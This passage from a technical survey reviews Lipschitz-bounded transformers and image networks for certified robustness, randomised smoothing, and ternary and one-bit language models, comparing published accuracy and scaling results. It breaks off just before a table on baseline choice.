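A Lipschitz bound would give a deterministic certificate for a whole transformer in a single run. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 145 million parameters under such bounds. After every training step, they limited how much each weight matrix could stretch its input. They also removed layer normalisation and rescaled attention, since ordinary attention has no Lipschitz bound that holds for all inputs.

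Accuracy here is the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly on internet text.

| Maximum stretch per matrix | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| No limit (baseline) | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |

The model with a bound of 10 was 18 points less accurate than the baseline. Matching the baseline took four times as much training text and a bound of 10²⁶⁴. The table does not isolate the effect of the bound, because the baseline had normalisation and other components that the restricted models lacked. Training failed when a model had neither normalisation nor weight limits.

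The bound grows so quickly because the effects of successive layers multiply. Suppose a simplified model has 12 layers, each with a feed-forward block containing two matrices that can stretch their input 16-fold. After a small correction for the activation function, each block can magnify a difference between inputs about 227 times. The block contributes a twelfth of its layer's output, and the rest is the layer's input passed through unchanged, so each layer can magnify a difference about 20 times. Twelve layers give a bound of about 4 × 10¹⁵ before counting attention, whose bound also grows with the size of its inputs. If no matrix can stretch its input, the layers do not magnify differences.

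A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to certify anything useful. Suppose the most likely token leads the next by 5 points, and the bound applies directly to that lead. The prediction is then guaranteed to hold only for input changes smaller than 5 × 10⁻²⁶⁴. Even in 64-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers close to 1 differ by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the guarantee does not cover even a rounding error. A bound of 10 would extend the guarantee to changes of up to 0.5, but replacing one token can move its vector by as much as 2 in the units that Newhouse and colleagues use. Even the less accurate model might therefore not be certified against a single-token change.

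The model may be less sensitive than its enormous bound allows. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 for the baseline. Newhouse and colleagues suggest that their bounds may be loose, and a tighter calculation might certify more without changing the model.

Results were better on a smaller task. A three-layer transformer trained on Shakespeare's text had a bound below 2 and a loss of 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline that may have been poorly tuned. The severe drop in accuracy appeared with the larger model and more varied text, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show whether model size or text variety mattered more.

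### What a proof about generated text would cover

Requiring the label to stay the same is precise for a classifier, but it is usually the wrong requirement for a model that writes text, since a good answer to a reworded question can use different words. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), which studies attackers who tamper with training data, gives the example of an answer that begins with "You". Under a classification certificate, any other first word would count as harmful.

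Certifying each token separately does not solve the problem, because a certificate for the tenth token holds only if the first nine stay the same, and changing any of them changes the probabilities of everything that follows. The change that matters may also be tiny, such as "2.3g" instead of "2.2g" in a chemistry procedure.

Requiring harmless answers is closer to what developers want, but Wadhwa and colleagues note that harmfulness has no complete formal definition. Their proofs depend on the oracle's judgment of which answers are harmful, so BEAVER counts any harmful answer the oracle misses as safe.

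The losses measured on small text classifiers, from about 2 to 20 points, are therefore a poor guide to how much a generative model would lose if it were trained to be verifiable. The proofs for those classifiers show that a label will not change under a fixed list of edits. The closest measurement for a generative model is the 18-point loss of the transformer with a bound of 10, but that bound limits the model's sensitivity and does not show whether its answers are true or safe.

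## Lipschitz-bounded image networks from millions to billions of parameters

Newhouse and colleagues' language model lost 18 points of accuracy under a Lipschitz bound of 10. Image classifiers work under tighter bounds, and researchers have trained image networks with a bound of 1 and up to 2 billion parameters.

### From a score difference to a certificate

Suppose a network has a Lipschitz bound of L for Euclidean distance, so moving the image by a distance δ moves its list of class scores by at most Lδ. If the winning score falls by a and the runner-up's rises by b, the list has moved by at least √(a² + b²), and the winner's lead has shrunk by a + b. Since a + b is never more than √2 · √(a² + b²), the lead shrinks by at most √2 · Lδ. The label therefore cannot change while

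δ < margin / (√2 · L),

where the margin is the lead on the unmodified image.

For example, if L = 1 and a network gives "cat" a score of 1.3 and "dog" 1.0, the margin is 0.3 and the certified radius is 0.3/√2, or 0.212. The image therefore counts as certified at the usual test radius of 36/255, or 0.141, but not at 72/255, or 0.282.

A large margin doesn't show that a prediction is robust unless the network's Lipschitz bound is also small. On one CIFAR-10 image from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but a change of about 0.07 flipped its label. A network with a Lipschitz bound of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

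These radii are small. On CIFAR-10, a Euclidean radius of 36/255 allows one colour value of one pixel to change by 36 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values to change by 0.65 steps each. The smaller of the two per-pixel radii in earlier sections, 2/255, allows every value to change by 2 steps, a Euclidean distance three times as large. The accuracies below are therefore not comparable with those of IBP-type networks.

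### Why the layers are orthogonal

Multiplying the bounds of all the layers gives a bound for the whole network, but this bound can be far too high. Suppose one layer halves the second of two coordinates and the next layer halves the first. Each layer has a bound of 1, so the product is 1. Together the layers halve every input, so the tightest bound is 0.5. Using the product therefore makes the certified radius half as large as it could be.

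Orthogonal layers avoid this. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input without changing its length, so a stack of these layers has a bound of exactly 1 at any depth. ReLU shortens vectors by setting negative values to zero, so these networks usually replace it with MaxMin, which preserves length by sorting values in pairs. For example, MaxMin turns (−1, 2) into (2, −1).

Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, cause a similar problem. If a block computes x + g(x) and g has a bound of 1, the standard bound for the block is 2. But changes in x and g(x) usually point in nearly perpendicular directions, so the block stretches a typical change by only about √2. Over 12 blocks, the standard bound is 4,096, compared with a typical stretch of 64. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) introduced LiResNet, which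 solves this by making g a single convolution. The whole block is then one linear operation, so a program can estimate its bound directly.

The LiResNet architecture made it possible to train deeper networks. On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy of a plain convolutional network fell from 64.0% with 6 blocks to 59.2% with 12, and training failed with 18. LiResNet's rose from 65.5% with 6 blocks to 66.9% with 30, then stopped improving.

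### Three ways to enforce the bound

The simplest method adds a penalty to the training loss that grows as the weights move away from orthogonality. For a single weight of 0.8, whose target is 1, one suitable correction step gives 0.944 and the next gives 0.995. The weights approach orthogonality but may not reach it.

LiResNet uses a different penalty, called GloRo, which estimates the network's Lipschitz bound during training and adds an artificial class to the output. This class is given the highest score that any rival class could reach within the radius, so an image is certified if its predicted class scores higher. Hu, Zou and colleagues changed the loss to act against all rival classes at once, because the closest rival kept changing on datasets with many classes.

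**Parameterization.** The optimiser changes unrestricted numbers, and a formula turns them into orthogonal weights each time the network runs during training. Several of these formulas start from a skew-symmetric matrix V, where each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal.

| Layer | Orthogonal matrix | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cayley | (I − V)(I + V)⁻¹ | Matrix inverses and Fourier transforms |
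| SOC | I + V + V²/2 + V³/6 + … | Several convolutions per image |
| BRO | I − 2U(UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀ, for any narrow matrix U of full rank | Smaller inverses and Fourier transforms |

For two inputs, V contains one free number t, and the SOC series sums to a rotation by t radians. Convolutions are harder because making a filter orthogonal does not make the convolution orthogonal. *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* (2021) therefore applies the Cayley formula after a Fourier transform, which turns the convolution into a separate matrix for each frequency.

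*Skew Orthogonal Convolutions* (2021) avoids the transform by cutting the series short. With k terms, the error is at most the size of V raised to the power k, divided by k!, so six terms leave an error of at most 0.14% when V has size 1. A program could add up the series once and store the result as a single filter, but *Orthogonium* (2026) notes that this filter is larger than the original and standard software is fast mainly for small filters, so the gain is limited.

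Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced BRO in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*. They put seven types of layer into the same LiResNet design and trained each version on CIFAR-10 with extra generated images. Certified accuracy ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%, with BRO highest. Memory use differed more. The graphics card could hold 12 BRO layers but only 6 Cayley layers.

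**Optimisation on the manifold.** The third method starts with orthogonal weights and changes the optimiser so that they stay orthogonal. Each step multiplies the weight matrix by a small rotation. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) computes this rotation with the same series as SOC, but three to five terms are usually enough because each step is tiny. Once per epoch (a full pass through the training data), it resets every matrix to the nearest orthogonal one to remove accumulated errors.

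This works for square matrices but not for convolution filters, so LipNeXt has no convolutions. Each block mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts a quarter of them by one position (a sixteenth in each of four directions), and reverses the mixing. It then applies a second orthogonal matrix and an activation. Shifting only moves values, so it preserves length. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%, because the network could not combine information from different parts of the image.

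### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The first table gives CIFAR-10 results without generated training images.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 32.1% |
| SOC (2021, later version) | 27 million | 76.3% | 62.6% | 36.0% |
| LiResNet (2023) | 49 million | 81.3% | 66.9% | – |
| LiResNet with extra dense layers (2023) | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 42.9% |
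| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |

Clean and certified accuracy both rose by about 10 points in five years. At similar sizes, LipNeXt and BRONet have almost the same certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, so LipNeXt's advantage at that radius comes mainly from being easier to scale up. Quadrupling LipNeXt's size raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 by 2.6 points.

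Hu, Zou and colleagues were the first to report deterministic certificates on ImageNet. This table again uses a radius of 36/255, and its times are for one machine with eight H100 processors.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6% | 35.0% | 5.3 |
| LiResNet with extra dense layers | 83 million | Yes | 49.0% | 38.3% | – |
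| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% | 37.6% | 10.5 |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% | 40.3% | 8.9 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% | 17.8 |

The parameter count for LiResNet comes from the LipNeXt paper; Hu, Zou and colleagues give 86 million.

The larger LipNeXt has about 23 times as many parameters as BRONet but takes only 1.7 times as long per epoch, partly because it trains in bfloat16, a fast low-precision number format. LiResNet became unstable in bfloat16, and BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers, which current software handles less efficiently. If the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt trained for 400 epochs, as LiResNet did, it took about five days on one such machine. No one has published a training time for the same network without the bound, so how much compute the bound adds is unknown.

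Certification adds almost no compute time. Hu, Zou and colleagues certified all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in less than a minute, whereas the complete verifier in CTBENCH averaged 27 seconds per CIFAR-10 image.

Larger radii reduce accuracy sharply. When Hu, Hu and Fredrikson trained the 2-billion-parameter network for a radius of 1, about seven times the earlier radius, it had 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for LiResNet.

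### The gap to unrestricted classifiers

ConvNeXt-Tiny with an added gate, described in the section on component swaps, reaches 83.0% accuracy on ImageNet with 28.6 million parameters. The best LipNeXt has about 70 times as many parameters but scores 26.0 points lower, making 2.5 times as many errors. ConvNeXt-Tiny is a small network, and the best unrestricted classifiers are well ahead of it, so they lead the best LipNeXt by more than 26 points.

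The gap is much smaller on CIFAR-10. With generated training images, a LipNeXt with 512 million parameters reached 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at 36/255. CTBENCH's ordinary network had a lower clean accuracy, 91.27%, but it was far smaller and had fewer training images. Hu, Zou and colleagues put the best unrestricted accuracy in the high 90s for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The same LipNeXt design reached 63.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, so the gap is more than 30 points there, compared with roughly 5 on CIFAR-10.

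The number of classes seems to explain much of this difference. Hu, Zou and colleagues trained LiResNet on subsets of ImageNet with 100 to 1,000 classes, both with ordinary training and with training for a certified radius of 1. From the smallest subset to the full dataset, the ordinary network's accuracy dropped by 10%, while the certified network's clean and certified accuracy dropped by 30%. They suggest that a certified network must separate every pair of classes by twice the radius, which becomes harder as classes are added.

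### How accuracy changes with LipNeXt's size

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson ran experiments on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes at a radius of 1. They varied the width (the number of channels), then the depth, then both at a fixed size of 1 billion parameters.

| Series | Layers | Width | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 32 | 1,024 | 64 million | 40.5% | 22.9% |
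| | 32 | 2,048 | 256 million | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| | 32 | 4,096 | 1 billion | 51.7% | 30.0% |
| Depth | 8 | 2,048 | 64 million | 30.7% | 22.4% |
| | 16 | 2,048 | 128 million | 43.5% | 24.7% |
| | 64 | 2,048 | 512 million | 47.0% | 26.9% |
| | 128 | 2,048 | 1 billion | 47.5% | 26.8% |
| Shape | 8 | 8,192 | 1 billion | 49.5% | 28.6% |
| | 16 | 5,792 | 1 billion | 50.4% | 29.2% |
| | 64 | 2,896 | 1 billion | 51.2% | 29.6% |
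| | 128 | 2,048 | 1 billion | 50.1% | 28.9% |

The first doubling of the width, which quadrupled the number of parameters, added 5.3 points of clean accuracy and 3.3 points of certified accuracy. The second doubling added 5.9 and 3.8 points, so the gains were not shrinking. Adding depth helped much less. Going from 32 to 128 layers also quadruples the parameters, but it added only 1.7 and 0.6 points, and certified accuracy had stopped rising by 64 layers.

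At 1 billion parameters, 32 layers gave the best result. The network with 128 layers and a width of 2,048 appears in two series with different accuracies, 47.5% and 50.1%, and the paper does not explain why. This difference is larger than the gap between the most and least accurate shapes at 1 billion parameters, so the best depth remains uncertain. Width keeps its advantage over depth with either figure.

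The gains look smaller on all 1,000 classes. Going from 1 to 2 billion parameters added 0.8 points of clean accuracy and 1.3 points of certified accuracy at a radius of 1. On 400 classes, the last increase in width, from 2,896 to 4,096, also doubled the parameters but added 3.2 and 1.8 points. Either the benefit of size is starting to level off or the full dataset is harder to improve on, and it is impossible to tell which from one doubling.

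The number of parameters a verifiable network would need to match ConvNeXt-Tiny depends heavily on the gain per doubling. At 36/255, the same doubling added 1.1 points of clean accuracy. If every further doubling added as much, matching ConvNeXt-Tiny would take about 24 doublings, or 16 million times as many parameters. At 3.2 points per doubling, it would take about eight doublings, or 256 times as many parameters.

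### Training on generated images

Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, can supply extra training data. The developers train the diffusion model only on the original training images, so it adds no outside information. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) measured the effect of this extra data on the LiResNet with extra dense layers at 36/255.

| Training images per batch | CIFAR-10, certified | CIFAR-100, certified |
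|---|---|---|
| Real only | 69.2% | 39.0% |
| One real to three generated | 78.1% | 50.1% |
| Generated only | 75.4% | 47.6% |

A gain of 9 to 11 points is larger than any gain from a new layer design. The paper suggests that generated images help because they are easier to classify on average. Lipschitz-bounded networks have trouble fitting even their training data, and hard or unusual images use up capacity that could go towards a robust boundary.

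In *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data* (NeurIPS 2024), Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues trained four kinds of Lipschitz-bounded network on CIFAR-10 with 50,000 to 10 million generated images. The best one for Euclidean distance rose from 64.4% to 69.1% certified accuracy. Beyond about 1 million generated images, gains were mostly negligible at every model size they tried.

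Altstidl and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which adversarial training, by contrast, still gained about 2.5 points of robustness when the number of generated images rose from 1 million to 100 million. For certified networks, they found that the benefit came with a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. Once generated images have closed that gap, only larger models, longer training or better methods can help. When they tried generated images with an IBP-type method, its performance became much worse.

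Brau and colleagues cite another CIFAR-10 measurement, in which each doubling of the training set added about 5 points of certified accuracy. At that rate, going from 50,000 images to 1 million would add more than 20 points, several times the gain Altstidl and colleagues observed. The rate therefore depends heavily on the network and the data.

On CIFAR-10, enlarging LipNeXt beyond 256 million parameters improved certified accuracy only when the training data included generated images. Without these images, larger networks gained clean accuracy but lost certified accuracy, a sign of overfitting. Doubling the size to 512 million parameters with generated images raised clean accuracy from 88.2% to 92.7% and certified accuracy at 36/255 from 79.2% to 81.7%. At 72/255, certified accuracy rose by only 0.6 points, so most of the gain was on images with small margins.

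On ImageNet, 2 million generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 3.1 points, to 40.7%. LipNeXt reached 41.2% with 2 billion parameters and no generated images. With the extra data, BRONet came within half a point of the certified accuracy of a network 23 times its size, although LipNeXt's clean accuracy was 4.7 points higher. Altstidl and colleagues warn that a different random seed or learning-rate schedule can change certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point, so the gap is weak evidence that LipNeXt is better at certification.

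### Networks built for per-pixel changes

Orthogonal matrices preserve Euclidean length, but they can greatly increase the largest change in any single value. Networks for the ℓ∞ norm therefore use the ℓ∞-distance neuron, which compares its inputs with a stored list of numbers and outputs the largest absolute difference plus a constant. If the inputs are (0.2, 0.9) and the stored numbers are (0.5, 0.4), the differences are 0.3 and 0.5, so the output is 0.5 plus the constant. Changing every input by up to 0.1 changes each difference by at most 0.1, so the output also changes by at most 0.1.

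A network of these neurons has a Lipschitz bound of 1 in the ℓ∞ norm, whatever values its parameters take. Changing the input by ε can therefore lower the winning score by at most ε and raise any other score by at most ε, so the certified radius is half the margin between the top two scores.

SortNet can use all the differences, not only the largest. It sorts them and takes a weighted sum, with weights that add up to at most 1. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the example gives 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.44, and the Lipschitz bound is still 1. To avoid sorting during training, SortNet approximates the sum by randomly dropping inputs and taking the largest remaining difference. Without dropout, the result is the largest of all the differences.

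Altstidl and colleagues trained both kinds of network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, for the training length with the highest certified accuracy.

| Network | Real images only | With generated images |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-distance network | 57.34% / 34.25% | 62.02% / 37.53% |
| SortNet with dropout | 53.38% / 39.72% | 53.29% / 41.32% |
| SortNet without dropout | 56.09% / 37.44% | 54.75% / 41.78% |

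Even without generated images, SortNet with dropout has certified accuracy about 4 percentage points higher than the best IBP-type networks at this radius, with similar clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the best SortNet reached only 27.58% clean and 17.28% certified accuracy.

These networks consist mostly of fully connected layers, so their compute grows with the square of their width. Altstidl and colleagues found that larger versions required too much compute to test. Nobody seems to have published a scaling series like LipNeXt's for the ℓ∞ norm.

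### Whether the bounds hold in practice

The certificate is only as reliable as the value of L. GloRo estimates L with the power method, which approaches the true value from below, so stopping early overstates the certified radius. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of GloRo's certification program that found exploitable errors. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though attacks succeeded within that distance. Lai and colleagues warn that the approximations in SOC can also raise a layer's bound above 1.

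Small errors multiply with depth. A 32-layer LipNeXt multiplies its input by 96 orthogonal matrices. If each one stretched its input by 0.1%, the true bound could be 1.001⁹⁶, or about 1.10, and a certificate for 36/255 would cover only 33/255. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson report that resetting the matrices once per epoch improves accuracy, but they do not say how far the matrices drift between resets. Brau and colleagues point out that with low-precision training, whether the bound holds depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

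### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, which the previous section described for text, also produces a Lipschitz bound. Brau and colleagues explain that with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the vote shares, after a standard transformation, have a Lipschitz bound of 1/σ.

Smoothing had a clear lead on CIFAR-10 in 2023 because it can start from an accurate unrestricted network. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* lists a smoothed classifier with 91.2% clean accuracy and 79.3% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25, compared with 87.0% and 69.5% for its own LiResNet. The largest LipNeXt has since exceeded the smoothed classifier's clean accuracy, but smoothing still certifies more images at larger radii. The smoothed classifier certified 65.5% at a radius of 0.5, while LipNeXt certified 55.8% at the easier radius of 0.42.

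Hu, Zou and colleagues say smoothing needs 100,000 runs per image to keep the chance of a false certificate to 0.1%. The full ImageNet validation set of 50,000 images would take 5 billion runs, so researchers usually test smoothing on about 500 of the images.

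## Language models with one-bit and ternary weights

The largest Lipschitz-bounded image network has 2 billion parameters. Developers have restricted weights to three values in much larger language models, including one with 27 billion parameters and another with 235 billion. They did this to reduce the computing resources needed to run the models, which have no certificates. But the models' results show how much accuracy large networks lose under one of the restrictions that can simplify proofs.

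### Rounding weights to one bit or three values

*The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced BitNet b1.58, a language model in which every weight is −1, 0 or +1 times a scaling factor shared by its whole weight matrix. A choice among three values carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of information. The rounding rule divides each weight by the mean absolute value of the matrix, rounds the result to the nearest whole number, and limits it to between −1 and 1.

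Take a matrix with only four weights: 0.90, −0.20, 0.05 and −0.65. Their absolute values add up to 1.80, so the mean is 0.45.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | −0.20 | 0.05 | −0.65 |
| Divided by 0.45 | 2.00 | −0.44 | 0.11 | −1.44 |
| Ternary | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| One-bit | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The last row follows the rule of the original 2023 BitNet, as described in *Binary Neural Networks for Large Language Model* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). The rule subtracts the mean of the weights, here 0.025, and keeps only the sign. Both the ternary and one-bit versions then multiply by 0.45. For the inputs 1, 2, 4 and 1, the original weights give a sum of 0.05, the ternary weights 0 and the one-bit weights 0.9. The one-bit version does badly here because it cannot give the third input a weight of zero.

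Training uses the same straight-through estimator as binarized image networks. It updates full-precision weights, so it takes at least as much compute as ordinary training. The same survey reports that BitNet b1.58 trains about 60% slower than its baseline.

### Training from scratch, switching late and converting

Developers can round the weights from the first training step, as in BitNet, or train in full precision for most of a fixed budget and switch to rounded weights near the end. They can also convert a finished model, usually with some further training.

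In *ParetoQ*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 125 million parameters on 100 billion tokens and varied the point at which rounding began. Accuracy peaked when full-precision training used about 90% of the tokens, and fell sharply when it used more. In separate tests on converted models, ternary accuracy stopped improving after about 30 billion tokens of further training.

Converting a full-precision model without further training fails. A 3-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues rounded to ternary weights scored 26.9% on ARC-Easy, a set of mostly four-choice science questions, which is close to guessing. With further training it scored 71.5%, compared with 72.6% for the full-precision original. This training changes the weights by about 40% of their original size, compared with 10% to 20% when rounding to three or four bits. Liu and colleagues interpret the larger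 change as a sign that training rebuilds the network's internal representations instead of making small corrections.

### BitNet b1.58 and the claim of parity

Ma and colleagues trained ternary models and 16-bit models with the same number of parameters on the same 100 billion tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. All results in this table are the developers' own.

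| Parameters | Perplexity, 16-bit | Perplexity, ternary | Average of seven tasks, 16-bit | Average of seven tasks, ternary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 million | 12.33 | 12.87 | 45.5% | 44.3% |
| 1.3 billion | 11.25 | 11.29 | 46.2% | 45.4% |
| 3 billion | 10.04 | 9.91 | 49.7% | 50.2% |

Ma and colleagues concluded that ternary models match full precision from 3 billion parameters upwards. Liu and colleagues object that the 16-bit baselines were weak by current standards. On WinoGrande, a two-choice test of common sense, Ma and colleagues' 16-bit model with 3 billion parameters scored 58.2%, while the Llama 3 model of that size scored 69.2% in the ParetoQ tests. The comparison between the ternary and 16-bit models is still fair in that both were trained on the same text. But they were trained on 100 billion tokens, and matching results at that point do not show that a ternary model could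 match a 16-bit model trained on far more text.

### Spectra's nine sizes

*Spectra* (Kaushal, Vaidhya and colleagues, 2024) trained pairs of ternary and 16-bit models at nine sizes, all on the same 300 billion tokens. The table gives their average accuracy on six tasks. The last column leaves out BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test. Always answering "yes" on BoolQ scores about 62%, which is higher than most of these models scored.

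| Parameters | 16-bit | Ternary | Gap in points | Gap without BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 million | 44.3% | 43.5% | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 190 million | 46.7% | 42.4% | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| 390 million | 48.5% | 46.4% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 560 million | 50.5% | 48.4% | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 830 million | 53.3% | 50.7% | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 1.1 billion | 54.9% | 51.6% | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 56.7% | 52.5% | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| 2.4 billion | 59.2% | 57.3% | 1.9 | 2.7 |
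| 3.9 billion | 61.4% | 60.7% | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Kaushal and colleagues emphasise that the largest ternary model matches its 16-bit counterpart on these tasks. If BoolQ is excluded, however, the gap between ternary and 16-bit models tends to widen up to 1.5 billion parameters, and most of the narrowing at larger sizes comes from the largest pair. Each model was trained only once, so that pair is weak evidence of a trend.

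The training recipes also differed. The ternary models used higher learning rates and batches half as large, so they received twice as many updates from the same text. Kaushal and colleagues lowered the ternary models' peak learning rate halfway through training and switched off weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, two-thirds of the way through. In a test on a ternary model with 1.1 billion parameters, each change lowered the final loss. The 16-bit models followed a standard schedule, and similar tuning might have improved them too.

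One-bit weights reduce accuracy more than ternary weights do. At 1.1 billion parameters, the one-bit model averages 48.8% on the six tasks, compared with 51.6% for the ternary model.

### The fitted law

Loss on held-out text gives a smoother picture than task scores. Kaushal and colleagues fitted the same formula to both families, where N is the number of parameters:

loss = A / N^0.26 + E

| | A | E |
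|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 159 | 1.67 |
| Ternary | 185 | 1.76 |

At 3.9 billion parameters, the formula gives a loss of 2.18 for 16-bit weights and 2.35 for ternary weights. As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the difference approaches 1.76 − 1.67 = 0.09. Under this formula the difference never disappears, although Kaushal and colleagues describe it as insignificant at large sizes. A difference of 0.09 lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 9%, a larger reduction than removing layer normalisation causes in any size of GPT-2.

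They also argue on theoretical grounds that convergence should be expected, because the weights of larger models have lower entropy and so need fewer bits. One of their two measures, differential entropy, does not support this. For normally distributed weights, it depends only on their spread, so halving every weight lowers it by one bit. But halving the weights also halves the scaling factor, so the ternary values do not change.

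The law also gives the number of extra parameters a ternary model needs to match a 16-bit model. The ternary model with 3.9 billion parameters had about the same loss as the 16-bit model with 1.1 billion, a ratio of 3.5. A ternary model would need roughly 15 billion parameters to match the 16-bit model with 3.9 billion, if the law holds at that size.

All these models were trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula does not show how the gap changes with more text. *Spectra 1.1* (2025) extended the series to 1.2 trillion tokens and found that ternary models gain more from additional text than from additional parameters. *Scaling Laws and Efficient Inference for Ternary Language Models*, a shorter account of this work, reports that ternary models also gain more from additional text than full-precision models do. If so, longer training should narrow the gap. The developers describe their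 models as competitive with Llama 1 7B, an older full-precision model.

### Equal parameters or equal memory

Ternary models look much better when compared at equal memory. Spectra's largest ternary model has an average score 7.4 points higher than the 16-bit model with 830 million parameters, and it takes up less memory (10.8 billion bits, compared with 13.3 billion).

This comparison is useful for choosing a model to run on a phone, but less useful for verification, where difficulty depends more on the number of neurons than on storage. The ternary model has 276,480 feed-forward neurons at each token position (30 layers of 9,216), while the 16-bit model has 98,304. A developer who chose the ternary model for its accuracy per bit would have 2.8 times as many neurons to verify.

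### ParetoQ's converted models

Liu and colleagues converted models with up to 8 billion parameters. The table averages scores on the five tasks they report at every model size, and the gaps are rounded after subtraction. Models with up to 1.5 billion parameters come from Meta's MobileLLM family, and the two largest come from Llama 3. Meta researchers also developed ParetoQ, so these results are again the developers' own.

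| Parameters | Full precision | Ternary | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 49.5% | 45.9% | 3.6 |
| 350 million | 58.1% | 51.9% | 6.2 |
| 600 million | 61.9% | 58.0% | 3.9 |
| 1 billion | 65.1% | 61.4% | 3.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 65.9% | 63.2% | 2.8 |
| 3 billion | 69.0% | 65.3% | 3.7 |
| 8 billion | 74.6% | 69.0% | 5.6 |

The models in each comparison have the same number of parameters, but only the ternary model was trained on the extra 30 billion tokens. Even so, the gap does not shrink steadily with size, and it is larger for the 8-billion-parameter model than for any other except the one with 350 million. The model family also changes, so that increase cannot be attributed to size alone.

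Better methods have reduced both the accuracy lost in conversion and the amount of further training. An earlier ternary version of the same 8-billion-parameter model lost 9.0 points after 100 billion tokens of further training, while ParetoQ lost 5.6 after 30 billion. Allowing a fourth value for each weight, which takes two bits, reduced the loss to 3.4 points.

### Models released in 2025 and 2026

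Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey (2026), in *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs*, examined 29 ternary models from seven families. Besides Spectra and ParetoQ, they include:

- BitNet 2B4T, a model with 2 billion parameters that Microsoft trained from scratch on 4 trillion tokens.
- Bonsai, with four models from 1.7 to 27 billion parameters.
- Maple, a reasoning model with 20 billion parameters, of which it uses about 1 billion for each token.
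- BitCPM-CANN, with four models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained from scratch.
- CAT-Q, which consists of ternary conversions of Qwen3 models with up to 235 billion parameters.

Georganas and colleagues measured storage and speed, so their results show that ternary models can be this large, but not how much accuracy they lose.

A newsletter post, *the existence proof*, describes BitNet 2B4T as competitive with five full-precision models across 16 tasks. Four of these models are smaller, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and the fifth, MiniCPM 2B, is the same size. Other developers trained all five on different data. This comparison can show that a ternary model is useful, but it cannot isolate the effect of ternary weights on accuracy.

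In a closer comparison in 2024, Ma and colleagues trained a ternary model with 3 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, following the data recipe of StableLM-3B, a full-precision model of the same size. They reported that it averaged 74.3% on five tasks, compared with 73.2% for StableLM-3B. Here too, differences in architecture and training settings could hide a loss of accuracy from the ternary weights.

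### How the choice of baseline decides the verdict

*Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (Veldanda, 2026) measured how much the choice of baseline matters, using networks with about 60,000 parameters. It began with Atome-LM, a tiny ternary model for microcontrollers whose developers had reported a perplexity 22% lower than that of a full-precision transformer with the same number of parameters. Each Atome-LM block mixes convolution, a recurrent pathway and attention, and a small router sets the proportions.

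Veldanda trained this design, along with a simpler recurrent network and transformers of several shapes, on short children's stories. Each setting had three runs. The table gives loss per byte of text.

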